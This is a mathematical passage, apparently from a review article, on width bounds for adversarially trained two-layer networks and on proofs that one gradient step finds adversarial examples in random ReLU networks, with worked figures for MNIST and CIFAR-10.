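Under their assumption about the tangent kernel, Gao and colleagues show that $W_*$, the most robust network within distance $R$ of the start, has a low robust loss. They do this by proving that a wide enough network near its random start can approximate any function in the kernel's space.

### The assumption about the kernel

Assumption 5.2 states that for every $\varepsilon>0$ the kernel's function space contains a function $g$ with $|g(x')-y_i|\le\varepsilon$ for every training example $i$ and every point $x'$ that the attacker may substitute for $x_i$. Gao and colleagues point out that for many activations one can check this by showing that the kernel is universal, meaning that its functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily well, uniformly over all inputs. Universality is enough because the perturbation sets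 of examples with different labels do not touch, so some continuous function equals $y_i$ on the perturbation set of each $x_i$, and the kernel's space contains functions arbitrarily close to it.

Their two-layer network has no bias terms, however, and without them some common kernels are not universal on the whole sphere. For ReLU and softplus, $\sigma'$ is ½ plus an odd function, so every function $g$ in the kernel's space is a linear function plus an even one, and $g(x)-g(-x)$ is linear in $x$. For example, six training points can lie at the corners of a regular hexagon with labels alternating between $+1$ and $-1$, so that opposite corners have opposite labels. In any three consecutive corners labelled $+1,-1,+1$, the middle corner, as a vector, is the sum of its two neighbours. If $g$ fits all six labels, then $\tfrac12(g(x)-g(-x))$ equals 1 at both neighbours, and linearity makes it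 2 at the middle corner, where it should be $-1$. So no function in the space fits these labels, even without an attacker, although neighbouring points are one unit apart.

Appending a constant coordinate that the attacker cannot change, and then rescaling, removes this obstacle because no two inputs are then opposite each other. Gao and colleagues suggest this fix for the squared ReLU, $\max(0,z)^2$, whose kernel has a similar restriction. Zhang and colleagues fix the last coordinate of every input at ½, and Li and Telgarsky also append a constant.

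### From the kernel to a finite network

Suppose that for every possible starting weight vector $w$ we choose a vector $v(w)$, and consider

$$h(x)=\mathbb E_{w\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\,v(w)\cdot x\;\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\big].$$

This is a linearised network with infinitely many neurons, in which $v(w)$ is the scaled displacement of the neuron that starts at $w$. A kernel sum $\sum_jc_jK(x,z_j)$ has this form, with $v(w)=\sum_jc_j\,\sigma'(w\cdot z_j)\,z_j$. If $\sigma'$ is bounded, the length of $v(w)$ is at most some constant $V$. Kernel sums come arbitrarily close to every function in the kernel's space, so one of them is close to the robust classifier $g$.

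A real network has only $m$ neurons, with random starting weights. If neuron $r$ moves by $a_r v(w_r)/\sqrt m$ and its twin moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, the linearised output is an average over the random neurons instead of the exact expectation. Each neuron moves at most $V/\sqrt m$, so the total distance is at most $V$ however wide the network is.

Replacing the expectation with an average causes an error of order at most $V\sqrt{d/m}$, uniformly over the sphere. The nonlinear part of the network adds an error of order $V^2/\sqrt m$. Both errors vanish as the width $m$ grows.

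Theorem 5.2 combines these steps. If the network's width is of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is a certain radius of the same order as $V$, then with probability 0.99 some setting of the weights within $R$ of the start has robust loss at most $\varepsilon$. The sampling error also requires a width of order $R^2d/\varepsilon^2$, which is larger when $d$ exceeds $R^2$. The convergence theorem for two layers also requires a width that scales as $R^4$, so the two results combine easily. By Corollary 5.1, adversarial training brings the surrogate loss itself below $\varepsilon$ in about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

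The radius $R$ depends on the training set, the perturbation sets and $\varepsilon$, and the theorem gives no formula for it. Assumption 5.2 is guaranteed to hold for a universal kernel, but the size of $R$ remains uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be false because they find no robust networks near the start. However, they let each neuron move only a constant divided by $\sqrt m$, and $R$ may be very large.

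### A width exponential in the dimension

For the squared ReLU, Gao and colleagues work out how the width depends on $\varepsilon$. Corollary C.1 drops Assumption 5.2, uses a mild condition on the data instead, and requires a width of order

$$m\ \gtrsim\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon^{d+1}}\log\frac1\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ depends on the data and the perturbation sets.

The exponent comes from turning an average error into a worst-case error. Francis Bach had proved a bound on the average squared error over the sphere, with a number of neurons roughly proportional to one over that error. But an attacker looks for the worst point. The approximation error is a Lipschitz function, so if it reaches $\varepsilon$ at one point, it is still of order $\varepsilon$ throughout a cap around that point with radius proportional to $\varepsilon$. The sphere has $d-1$ dimensions, so the cap covers a share of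 it proportional to $\varepsilon^{d-1}$ and adds about $\varepsilon^2\cdot\varepsilon^{d-1}$ to the average squared error. To rule out any such cap, the average must fall below order $\varepsilon^{d+1}$.

MNIST images of handwritten digits have $28\times28=784$ pixels, so $d=784$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, and leaving out $C$ and the logarithm, the formula gives a width of $10^{785}$. For comparison, the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the width by $2^{785}$, or about $10^{236}$.

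The constant $C$ makes matters worse because it includes factors exponential in $d$ and the size of the target function in the kernel's space. To bound that size, Gao and colleagues use a function with at least $(d+3)/2$ bounded derivatives, or 394 for MNIST. A function that switches from one label to the other across a narrow gap has very large high-order derivatives.

They offer these approximation results only as qualitative guidance, and ask whether the bound could depend on a lower dimension hidden in the data. If ten underlying factors explained the variation among digits, and 10 could replace 784 in the exponent, the same formula would give $10^{11}$.

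### One bump for each training example

Robust training needs only one function with the right values on $n$ small balls, whereas a universal kernel can approximate every continuous function. Zhang and colleagues construct such a function explicitly. They consider a two-layer ReLU network with random biases, inputs of length 1 and attacks with $\ell_2$ radius $\rho$.

From here on, let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between any two training inputs. Zhang and colleagues call the training set $\gamma$-separable if

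$$\gamma\ \le\ \delta(\delta-2\rho).$$

A positive $\gamma$ requires $\delta>2\rho$, so that no two perturbation balls touch. The product on the right comes from inner products. For two vectors of length 1, $u\cdot v=1-\|u-v\|^2/2$. Suppose the attacker moves $x_i$ to $\tilde x_i$, at most $\rho$ away. Then

$$x_i\cdot\tilde x_i\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\rho^2}2,\qquad x_j\cdot\tilde x_i\ \le\ 1-\frac{(\delta-\rho)^2}2\quad\text{for } j\ne i,$$

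because $\tilde x_i$ is still at least $\delta-\rho$ away from every other example. The difference between the two thresholds is $\delta(\delta-2\rho)/2$. A single inner product therefore shows whether a point belongs to the ball around $x_i$ or to the ball around another example, with a gap of at least $\gamma/2$ between the two cases.

Let $q$ be a polynomial in one variable that is close to 1 above the upper threshold and close to 0 below the lower one. The robust function is

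$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x).$$

At an attacked version of example $j$, the $j$-th term is close to $y_j$ and the other $n-1$ terms are close to 0. If every value of $q$ is within $\varepsilon/(3n)$ of its target, the whole sum is within $\varepsilon/3$ of $y_j$. The choice of $q$, which takes a single number as input, does not depend on the input dimension.

A polynomial that has to rise from 0 to 1 within a narrow gap needs a high degree. Zhang and colleagues use a degree of at most

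$$D=\frac{24}\gamma\,\ln\frac{48n}\varepsilon .$$

Eremenko and Yuditskii had shown that the degree must grow nearly in proportion to one over the gap, so a better polynomial could not improve the dependence on $\gamma$ much. The coefficients of $q$ may be as large as order $2^{6D}/\gamma$. Since $D$ contains a logarithm divided by $\gamma$, a quantity of size $2^{O(D)}$ is a power of $n/\varepsilon$ with an exponent proportional to $1/\gamma$.

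To make the network reproduce $f^*$, Zhang and colleagues divide its neurons into $n$ blocks of nearly equal size, each of which produces the bump for one example. A lemma by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang expresses a polynomial of $x_i\cdot x$ as a weighted average over random neurons that are switched on at $x$. The weights in this average are at most $2^{O(D)}$ here. Because the last coordinate of the inputs is fixed, changing a neuron's last weight adds the same amount to its output at every input where it is switched on, so small changes to these weights can produce the average that the lemma requires.

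This gives a robust network near the start whose width is polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$, so the dimension no longer appears in an exponent. The online-learning argument then shows that ordinary adversarial training, without projection, reaches a surrogate loss of at most $\varepsilon$.

### Keeping the network linear at every input

The blocks produce $f^*$ in the linearised network, and the real network must agree with the linearised one at every point an attacker could choose. Zhang and colleagues bound the difference for a network whose weights and biases start with variance $1/m$ and whose output weights are fixed at $\pm m^{-1/3}$. If every neuron stays within $R/m^{2/3}$ of its start, the largest difference between the two networks over all allowed inputs is at most of order $R^2/m^{1/6}$.

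As in Gao and colleagues' ReLU proof, the error comes from neurons that switch on or off. At a fixed input, the number fed into a neuron's ReLU is typically of size $1/\sqrt m$. A movement of $R/m^{2/3}$ can change the number's sign only if the number starts within that distance of zero, which happens with probability of order $R/m^{1/6}$. About $Rm^{5/6}$ of the $m$ neurons can therefore switch. Each changes the output by at most about $m^{-1/3}\cdot R/m^{2/3}=R/m$, so together they change it by at most about $R^2/m^{1/6}$. The output before training is also at most of order $m^{-1/6}$, so cancelling pairs of neurons are unnecessary.

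A fine grid of points then extends the bound to all inputs, much as in Gao and colleagues' proof. This step would need a width exponential in $d$ with the failure probabilities in earlier papers on ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues show that the bound fails at a given point with probability at most about $e^{-m^{1/3}}$, up to a constant in the exponent, so a width of order $d^3$ is enough. For MNIST, $d^3$ is about $4.8\times10^8$. The width in Gao and colleagues' theorem for deep networks is of order $d^2$.

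### When "polynomial" stays modest

The width is polynomial in $n/\varepsilon$ only when $\gamma$ is fixed. Zhang and colleagues argue that $\gamma$ is usually large. Two random inputs in high dimension, both with last coordinate ½, have an inner product of about ¼, so they are about $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$ apart. Zhang and colleagues take $\rho$ to be at most 1/20 in practice. Real images can be much closer together than random inputs. The table compares the random-input distance with $\delta=0.3$, using $\rho=0.05$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

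| | $\delta=\sqrt{1.5}$ | $\delta=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=\delta(\delta-2\rho)$ | $1.38$ | $0.06$ |
| $1/\gamma$ | $0.73$ | $16.7$ |
| $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ | $1.4\times10^4$ | $10^{95}$ |
| Degree bound $D$ | $296$ | $6{,}797$ |

In the first column, the term $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ grows more slowly than $n$. In the second, it is impractically large. At $\delta=0.11$, where the balls almost touch, the exponent $1/\gamma$ is 909.

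The theorem allows the width to be any fixed power of the third row, and the power in the proof is large. The construction needs more than $2^{12D}$ neurons, which is over $10^{1{,}000}$ even in the first column. Zhang and colleagues did not try to make these constants small, and they call one of the steps crude. Their result improves on Corollary C.1 in how the requirement grows. In the first column, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies $2^{12D}$ by about $4\times10^{43}$ whatever the input dimension. In Corollary C.1, the factor for MNIST was $10^{236}$, and its exponent doubles whenever the dimension doubles.

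Weakening the attacker improves the width bound surprisingly little. Even with no attack ($\rho=0$), $\delta=0.3$ gives $\gamma=0.09$ and $1/\gamma=11.1$. Ordinary training theory requires a width only polynomial in one over the separation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound should shrink to something similar as $\rho$ approaches zero, but does not. Much of the width their bound requires at small $\delta$ therefore comes from the polynomial construction rather than from robustness.

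### Distances between CIFAR-10 images

To check that separation is a realistic assumption, Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 images from the CIFAR-10 training set and measured the $\ell_2$ distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the whole set. They concluded that probably only a very small fraction of the images have a very close neighbour.

The theorem, though, depends on the smallest distance among all pairs, and 50,000 images form 1.25 billion pairs. A single pair of near-duplicates can make $\gamma$ tiny or negative, and a sample of 1% of the images could easily miss it. Zhang and colleagues propose leaving the few images in such pairs out of the training set and counting them as errors. This is reasonable if they are a small fraction of the data, but the separation of the remaining images still determines the exponent.

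*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports $\ell_\infty$ distances between images of different classes over the whole dataset. The smallest distance between two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels was 0.212 of the pixel range, almost seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.220. At this radius, CIFAR-10 therefore comfortably meets Gao and colleagues' requirement that perturbation sets with different labels never touch. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, was also well separated except for three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

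These figures don't determine $\delta$. An $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.212 guarantees only that the $\ell_2$ distance is at least 0.212, which is less than 1% of the norm of a typical CIFAR-10 image, although the true $\ell_2$ distances are probably much larger. Zhang and colleagues also need images of the same class to be far apart. If two images with label $+1$ nearly coincide, both of their bumps are close to 1 there, so $f^*$ is near 2 instead of 1. This seems to be a side effect of adding bumps rather than a real obstacle to robustness, since one bump could cover both images. Images whose balls only partly overlap would need a more careful construction.

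### Later bounds and the separation

*A Sublinear Adversarial Training Algorithm* (Gao, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation in each training step but not the required width. Its activation outputs zero until the input passes a small positive threshold, so few neurons are active on any input, and a search structure finds them without checking all $m$ neurons. The paper keeps the same separation condition and a width polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$. The difference between the network and its linearisation shrinks as $m^{-1/10}$, more slowly than before, so halving it requires a network 1,024 times wider instead of 64 times.

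Li and Telgarsky do not assume separation. They call the condition in Zhang and colleagues' theorem strong, though Zhang and colleagues call it natural. In their setting, labels may be noisy and the perturbation sets of different classes may overlap, in which case no classifier reaches zero robust loss. They therefore compare the trained network with the best possible predictor on fresh examples. The required width is of order $R_\varepsilon^8/\varepsilon^8$, up to logarithms, where $R_\varepsilon$ measures an infinitely wide network whose robust loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. $R_\varepsilon$ is essentially $V$, the largest displacement vector in Gao and colleagues' construction. Li and Telgarsky prove that $R_\varepsilon$ is finite but do not bound it in terms of the data. They also show that with $\sqrt n$ neurons, $n$ training steps and suitable scaling, the robust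 test loss tends to the optimum as $n$ grows, but they do not say how many examples that takes.

Separation still affects $R_\varepsilon$. For ReLU, $h$ changes by at most $Vs$ between two inputs a distance $s$ apart. If the perturbation balls of two examples with different labels come within $s$ of each other, a function that is $+1$ on one and $-1$ on the other needs $V\ge 2/s$. With $\delta=0.3$ and $\rho=0.05$, the gap between the balls is about 0.2, so $V$ must be at least 10. This lower bound grows only as $1/s$, while the upper bound from the polynomial construction is exponential in $1/\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a width polynomial in $1/\gamma$ would be enough.

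## One gradient step fools a random network

Gao and colleagues' theorem allows any attack, so it does not explain why following the gradient finds adversarial examples or why the changes can be so small. Untrained networks with random weights already show both effects. They behave almost like linear functions near each input, and in a linear function of many variables, small changes to each variable can add up to a large change in the output.

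### Many small changes that add up

In a linear classifier with output $w\cdot x$, changing each coordinate by only $\rho$ can shift the output by an amount that grows with $d$. FGSM exploits this effect, and Goodfellow and colleagues trace adversarial examples to it.

Whether this changes the answer depends on the size of the original output. Suppose every weight is $\pm1/\sqrt d$ and every coordinate of $x$ is $\pm1$, with signs unrelated to those of the weights. Most of the $d$ terms in $w\cdot x$ cancel, leaving an output of size about 1. The terms in the dot product of $w$ with the perturbation all have the same sign, so they add up to $\rho\sqrt d$ in size. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt d$ is 55.4, so $\rho=0.018$ shifts the output by about 1. If every sign in $x$ matched its weight, the output would be 55.4 and the attacker would need $\rho=1$. A linear classifier is fragile at inputs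 nearly perpendicular to its weights, and a random weight vector is nearly perpendicular to almost any given input.

Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less, by only about $\rho$, because its terms cancel too. Training on such noise is also a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a random change of $\pm\rho$ in every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training.

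Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. They attributed the linearity to components such as ReLU, which designers choose because linear behaviour makes training easier. Their evidence was experimental, and proofs came later for networks with random weights.

### Output, gradient and curvature

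Bubeck and colleagues study the two-layer network with random signs $a_r$. They scale the input to have norm $\sqrt d$ and each $w_r$ to have norm about 1, and $w_r\cdot x$ is a standard normal variable, written $Z$ below. How the network responds to an attack depends on the sizes of three quantities.

The output is a sum of $m$ independent terms with random signs, divided by $\sqrt m$, so for a wide network it is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance $\mathbb E[\sigma(Z)^2]$. For ReLU the variance is ½, so a typical output is about 0.7 in absolute value.

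The squared length of the input gradient is close to $\mathbb E[\sigma'(Z)^2]$, which for ReLU is also ½, so the gradient has length about 0.7 as well.

The third size is the curvature, which limits how fast the gradient can change. For smooth $\sigma$, the second derivative of $f$ in a fixed direction $v$ of length 1 is

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,(w_r\cdot v)^2\,\sigma''(w_r\cdot x).$$

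Each $(w_r\cdot v)^2$ is about $1/d$, and the random signs keep the sum at order $1/d$. But an attacker may pick the worst direction. A grid that covers all directions needs exponentially many points in $d$, and the largest of that many nearly normal values is about $\sqrt d$ times a typical one. So the maximum curvature is of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. Moving a distance $R$ changes the gradient by at most about $R/\sqrt d$, which is negligible until $R$ approaches $\sqrt d$, the norm of the input.

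So the output is about 1 away from zero, the slope is about 1, and the slope hardly changes over distances much longer than 1.

### Why the sign flips

Lemma 1 of Bubeck and colleagues turns this picture into a proof. Suppose the attacker wants to change the output by $\Delta$. If $f$ were linear, the shortest perturbation that does so would be

$$u=\frac{\Delta}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x),\qquad \|u\|=\frac{|\Delta|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

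Let $\beta$ be the largest relative change in the gradient within that distance, so that $\|\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\|\le\beta\|\nabla f(x)\|$ whenever $\|v\|\le\|u\|$. Now follow the output along the straight path $g(t)=f(x+tu)$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Its slope is

$$g'(t)=u\cdot\nabla f(x+tu)=\Delta+u\cdot\big(\nabla f(x+tu)-\nabla f(x)\big).$$

The last term is at most $\|u\|\cdot\beta\|\nabla f(x)\|=\beta|\Delta|$ in absolute value. Integrating over the path gives

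$$\big|f(x+u)-f(x)-\Delta\big|\le\beta|\Delta|.$$

With $\Delta=-2f(x)$, the output of a linear function would be exactly $-f(x)$, and the true output is within $2\beta|f(x)|$ of that value. If $\beta<\tfrac12$, the true output therefore has the opposite sign to $f(x)$. The step has length $2|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which is of order 1 because $|f(x)|$ and $\|\nabla f(x)\|$ are both of order 1.

The theorems fix the multiple of the gradient in advance instead of tuning it to $f(x)$. Let $p$ be the probability of failure that one is prepared to accept. Theorem 1 covers any non-constant $\sigma$ that is Lipschitz and has a Lipschitz derivative. If

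$$m\ \ge\ C_1\log^3\tfrac1p\qquad\text{and}\qquad d\ \ge\ C_2\,\log\tfrac mp\,\log\tfrac1p,$$

then with probability at least $1-p$ a single step along the gradient, of length at most $C_4\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$, flips the sign. The constants depend only on $\sigma$.

The second condition caps the width by requiring $\log m$ to stay well below $d$. This cap comes from the proof's need to control the gradient between grid points. The bound there grows like $\sqrt m$, so a wider network needs a finer grid with more points. Bubeck and colleagues suspected that a better argument would remove the cap for smooth activations.

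A steady gradient also rules out much smaller adversarial perturbations. If the gradient changes by at most a fraction $\beta$ within a distance $r$ of $x$, the output can move by at most $(1+\beta)r\|\nabla f(x)\|$ over that distance, so no attack succeeds with a perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|/\big((1+\beta)\|\nabla f(x)\|\big)$. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves probabilistic guarantees on the distance to the nearest adversarial example for deep random networks of infinite width.

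### ReLU and its three length scales

The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero or undefined, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in the gradient directly. They distinguish three ranges of distance from the input:

- At distances comparable to $\sqrt d$, the function may be very complicated.
- At distances well below $\sqrt d$, the gradient is nearly constant. A successful attack needs only a distance of about 1, so it takes place here.
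- At distances far below 1, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, and smoothness arguments fail.

The smallest scale matters because the proof must pass from grid points to the points between them. Bubeck and colleagues show that at most $4d$ neurons can switch between a grid point and its surroundings. Together these change the gradient by about $\sqrt{d/m}$, up to logarithms, which is small only if the network is wider than $d$. Theorem 2 therefore reaches the conclusion of Theorem 1 under the conditions

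$$m\ \ge\ C_1\,d\log^2d\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac d{\log d}\ \ge\ C_2\,\log^4m\,\log\tfrac1p .$$

The second condition allows widths up to roughly $e^{d^{0.24}}$. With every constant and $\log(1/p)$ set to 1, no width satisfies both conditions until $d$ reaches about 2.4 million. For CIFAR-10, the first condition requires a width of at least about 198,000 and the second a width below 84. Theorem 2 describes the limit of large $d$, so experiments are needed to find how large $d$ must be before its conclusion holds in practice.

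Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks and tried 100 random inputs on each. With one hidden layer and both $d$ and $m$ above 50, a step along the gradient flipped the sign of the output for every input. The multiple of the gradient needed to flip it stayed about the same across all values of $d$ and $m$. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although the sizes needed for every attack to succeed appeared to grow with depth.

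### A perturbation of norm 3

For a wide ReLU network, the output is roughly normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{1/2}$, and the gradient has length about $\sqrt{1/2}$. If the network were linear, the distance from $x$ to the nearest point where the output is zero would be $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. This ratio is roughly distributed as the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so its median is about 0.67 and it is below 3 in about 99.7% of cases.

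For $d=3{,}072$, as in CIFAR-10, the input has norm 55.4, so a perturbation of norm 3 is 5.4% of the input's norm. Spread over all coordinates, the perturbation is about 0.05 per coordinate, compared with a typical input coordinate of size 1. For an image with pixel values around 0.5, 5.4% is about 7/255 per pixel, just under the usual attack radius of 8/255. The median perturbation is 1.2% of the input's norm, or 1.6/255 per pixel.

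Such a step rotates the input by about 0.054 radians. About 1.7% of neurons switch, because their boundaries lie between the original and perturbed inputs. These switches change the gradient by a vector of length about $\sqrt{0.017}=0.13$, which is 18% of the gradient's length. Even if all of that change reduced the step's effect, the step would still succeed for about 98.5% of inputs.

Larger images need a smaller change relative to their size. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has $d=150{,}528$ and $\sqrt d=388$. A perturbation of norm 3 is 0.8% of the input, or about 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Half of all inputs would need a change of less than a quarter of that step per pixel, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store in every pixel.

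| | CIFAR-10 image | 224 × 224 photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension $d$ | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Norm 3 as a share of the input | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| The same, per pixel | 6.9/255 | 1.0/255 |
| Median perturbation, per pixel | 1.6/255 | 0.2/255 |

### One direction for nearly every input

The attacker does not even need the gradient at the particular input. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof also works for a step along

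$$v=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_rw_r,$$

which depends only on the weights. About half the neurons are on at any input, so the gradient consists of $\tfrac12v$ plus a remainder roughly perpendicular to $v$. The slope along $v$ is therefore about 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the attacker has to go 1.4 times as far. In the CIFAR-10 example, a perturbation of norm 4.2, or 7.7% of the input, does the work of the earlier one. The attacker subtracts it where the output is positive and adds it where the output is negative. Experimenters had already found "universal" perturbations, single patterns that fool trained networks on many different images.

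### Narrower, wider and deeper networks

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first proof that gradients find adversarial examples in random networks, using many small steps. It considers ReLU networks in which each layer's width is a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's. A random matrix with far more columns than rows can still produce outputs in every direction after the columns for inactive neurons are removed. For an input of norm $\sqrt d$, this implies that the gradient's norm stays above some constant everywhere within a distance of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ from the input. The gradient may change direction, but a path that keeps following it downhill lowers the output at a steady rate and passes zero after a length of order $\sqrt{\log d}$.

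Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the layers need not shrink. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for most wide two-layer networks. Later work settled the two cases their ReLU theorem did not cover, widths near $d$ and widths exponential in $d$.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step attack to any fixed number of layers. Its theorem requires the narrowest layer, counting the input as a layer, to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest. The narrowest layer so far matters because every later layer depends on the input only through it, so the proof needs a grid only in that layer's lower-dimensional space. With one hidden layer and $m=d$, the condition holds for all large enough $d$, which closes the gap near $d$. But the proof uses the 240th power of the logarithm for one hidden layer, so even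 with the other constants set to 1, it starts to apply only at $d\approx10^{781}$.

Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Their result holds however fast the width grows with $d$, and also for the random functions that networks become at infinite width. This rules out the possibility, left open by the earlier limits, that extremely wide networks are more robust. Bubeck and colleagues had expected the exponential case to differ in nature, at least for ReLU.

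The proof avoids the grid by asking for less. Earlier proofs showed that the gradient is steady in every direction around $x$, whereas the attack travels in only one. The difficulty is that this direction depends on the same random weights as the function. But the gradient at $x$ depends on the first layer's weights in a limited way: given the numbers $w_r\cdot x$, the parts of the $w_r$ perpendicular to $x$ are still fresh random vectors. Montanari and Wu use this to write the gradient as

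$$\nabla f(x)=\alpha_1x+\alpha_2z,$$

where $z$ is a random normal vector perpendicular to $x$, $\alpha_1$ is of order $1/d$ and $\alpha_2$ is close to a constant divided by $\sqrt d$. They then compute the output after the step in the same manner. The activation need only be continuous and non-constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial.

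The trade-off is a weaker guarantee on the chance of success. The general theorem gives no rate. A second theorem, for two layers and Lipschitz activations, bounds the failure probability by terms that include constant multiples of $d^{-1/4}$ and $m^{-1/4}$. For CIFAR-10, $d^{-1/4}$ is about 0.13 before multiplying by the constant.

| | Networks | Widths | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer much narrower than the last | many small steps |
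| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth, two layers | below exponential in $d$ | one step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU, two layers | $d\log^2d$ to about $e^{d^{0.24}}$ | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | narrowest above a power of the log of the widest | one step |
| Montanari and Wu | general, fixed depth | any, if all grow with $d$ | one step |

Bartlett and colleagues prove that when a ReLU network has at least $d^3$ layers of suitable width, its output is nearly constant over the whole sphere with probability at least 0.9. The output then has the same sign everywhere, so the network has no adversarial examples on the sphere. This happens because each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between inputs. Two opposite inputs are at 90° after one layer, about 71° after two and 60° after three. For CIFAR-10, $d^3$ is 29 billion layers, so the result shows only that some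 restriction on depth is necessary. The paper leaves open how sensitivity declines between a fixed depth and $d^3$ layers.

### When high-dimensional geometry forces adversarial examples

Another argument uses only the geometry of the input space. On a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, with $d$ large, each coordinate of a random point is nearly a standard normal variable. All but about 0.13% of the sphere therefore lies within a distance of roughly 3 of the half where the first coordinate is negative. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least as much of the sphere lies within the same distance of any other set that fills half of it. So if a classifier gives each label to half the sphere, at least about 99.7% of points are within distance 3 of a point with the other label.

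This figure matches the one for the attack on the ReLU network, for the same reason. A linear classifier through the centre divides the sphere into two half-spheres. For inputs spread evenly over the sphere, no classifier that divides it equally can do better than a linear one.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) applies this geometry to random networks at a fixed input. Rotating the first layer's random weights does not change their distribution, so the proof can treat the fixed input as a random one. The proof is short and covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. For odd activations, where $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, only the first layer has to be random, and there can be any number of later layers of any width.

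The theorem is less informative about ordinary photographs because its $d$ is the number of channels at each position. A colour image has three, so the bound is vacuous unless the first layer processes the image in large separate patches. Daniely also gives no method for finding the adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu make the same criticism of isoperimetry in general, which explains why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why a single gradient step finds them. They suggest that a very deep network whose output is often positive and often negative could have adversarial examples nearby but be too rough for one step to reach them.

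Daniely and Schacham raise a deeper objection. When the distribution of inputs causes adversarial examples, every classifier is vulnerable, yet people recognise images without being fooled in this way. The interesting cases are those in which a robust classifier exists but the network is not robust. Their theorem covers these cases because it holds for any distribution of inputs. CIFAR-10 seems to be such a case, since its images of different classes are several attack radii apart.

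### Random networks and trained ones

All the one-step theorems assume that the input is fixed before the weights are drawn. Training reverses this order because it fits the weights to the inputs. It can enlarge the output at a training example without enlarging the gradient, so the attacker has to change the input more. In the linear example, aligning $w$ with $x$ raised the required change per coordinate from 0.018 to 1. Training can have this effect in practice, since adversarial training produces networks that resist a single gradient step fairly well.

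In experiments, ordinarily trained networks still show much of the same behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten class scores of a digit classifier while moving one image along the attack direction. The scores were nearly piecewise linear, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. A single step with $\rho=0.1$, on images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, gave a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier an error rate of 87%.

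They also tested a network built from radial basis functions, which respond only near particular points and so are far from linear. It misclassified 55% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 98% for a maxout network, which is more linear. This supports the linear explanation, although the radial basis network was also too simple to classify well.

The sizes of these perturbations fit the theory less well. The attacks on digits used $\rho=0.25$, and changing all 784 pixels by that amount gives a perturbation of norm 7. A typical MNIST digit has a norm of about 9, so the perturbation is roughly three quarters of the input's norm, while $1/\sqrt d$ is 3.6%. People can still read the attacked digits, but attacks this large provide little evidence about whether trained networks are as sensitive as random ones.

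Daniely and Schacham's small experiment is closer to the theorems. They trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even digits from odd ones, and scaled every image to norm 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. A distance of 3 would be 11% of the norm. The median for a random network of the same input dimension is 2.4%, so the trained networks were somewhat harder to fool, but not by a large factor.

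Adversarial training makes its first attack on the random network. In Gao and colleagues' deep networks, the random network is an ordinary random function, so a gradient step is likely to succeed. Their two-layer networks are initialised antisymmetrically, so the output and its input gradient are zero everywhere and the first attack has no direction to follow. From the second step on, the attacks target a function that training has changed. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the near-linearity. That depends on how far the weights move, and training can also create new fragile directions.

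## Networks that barely move in training

Wang and colleagues extend the one-step attack from random networks to trained networks in the near-start regime. They prove that, for a given input and almost any random draw of the starting weights, the attack works on every nearby network, so it works on whichever one training produces.

### Every nearby network at once

Their network is the two-layer ReLU network with independent random signs, standard normal starting weights and inputs of length 1. It counts as lazy if no neuron has moved further than $C_0/\sqrt m$ from its start, for some constant $C_0$. Let $p$ be the accepted probability of failure. Theorem 3.1 requires a width of at least order $\log(1/p)$ that also satisfies

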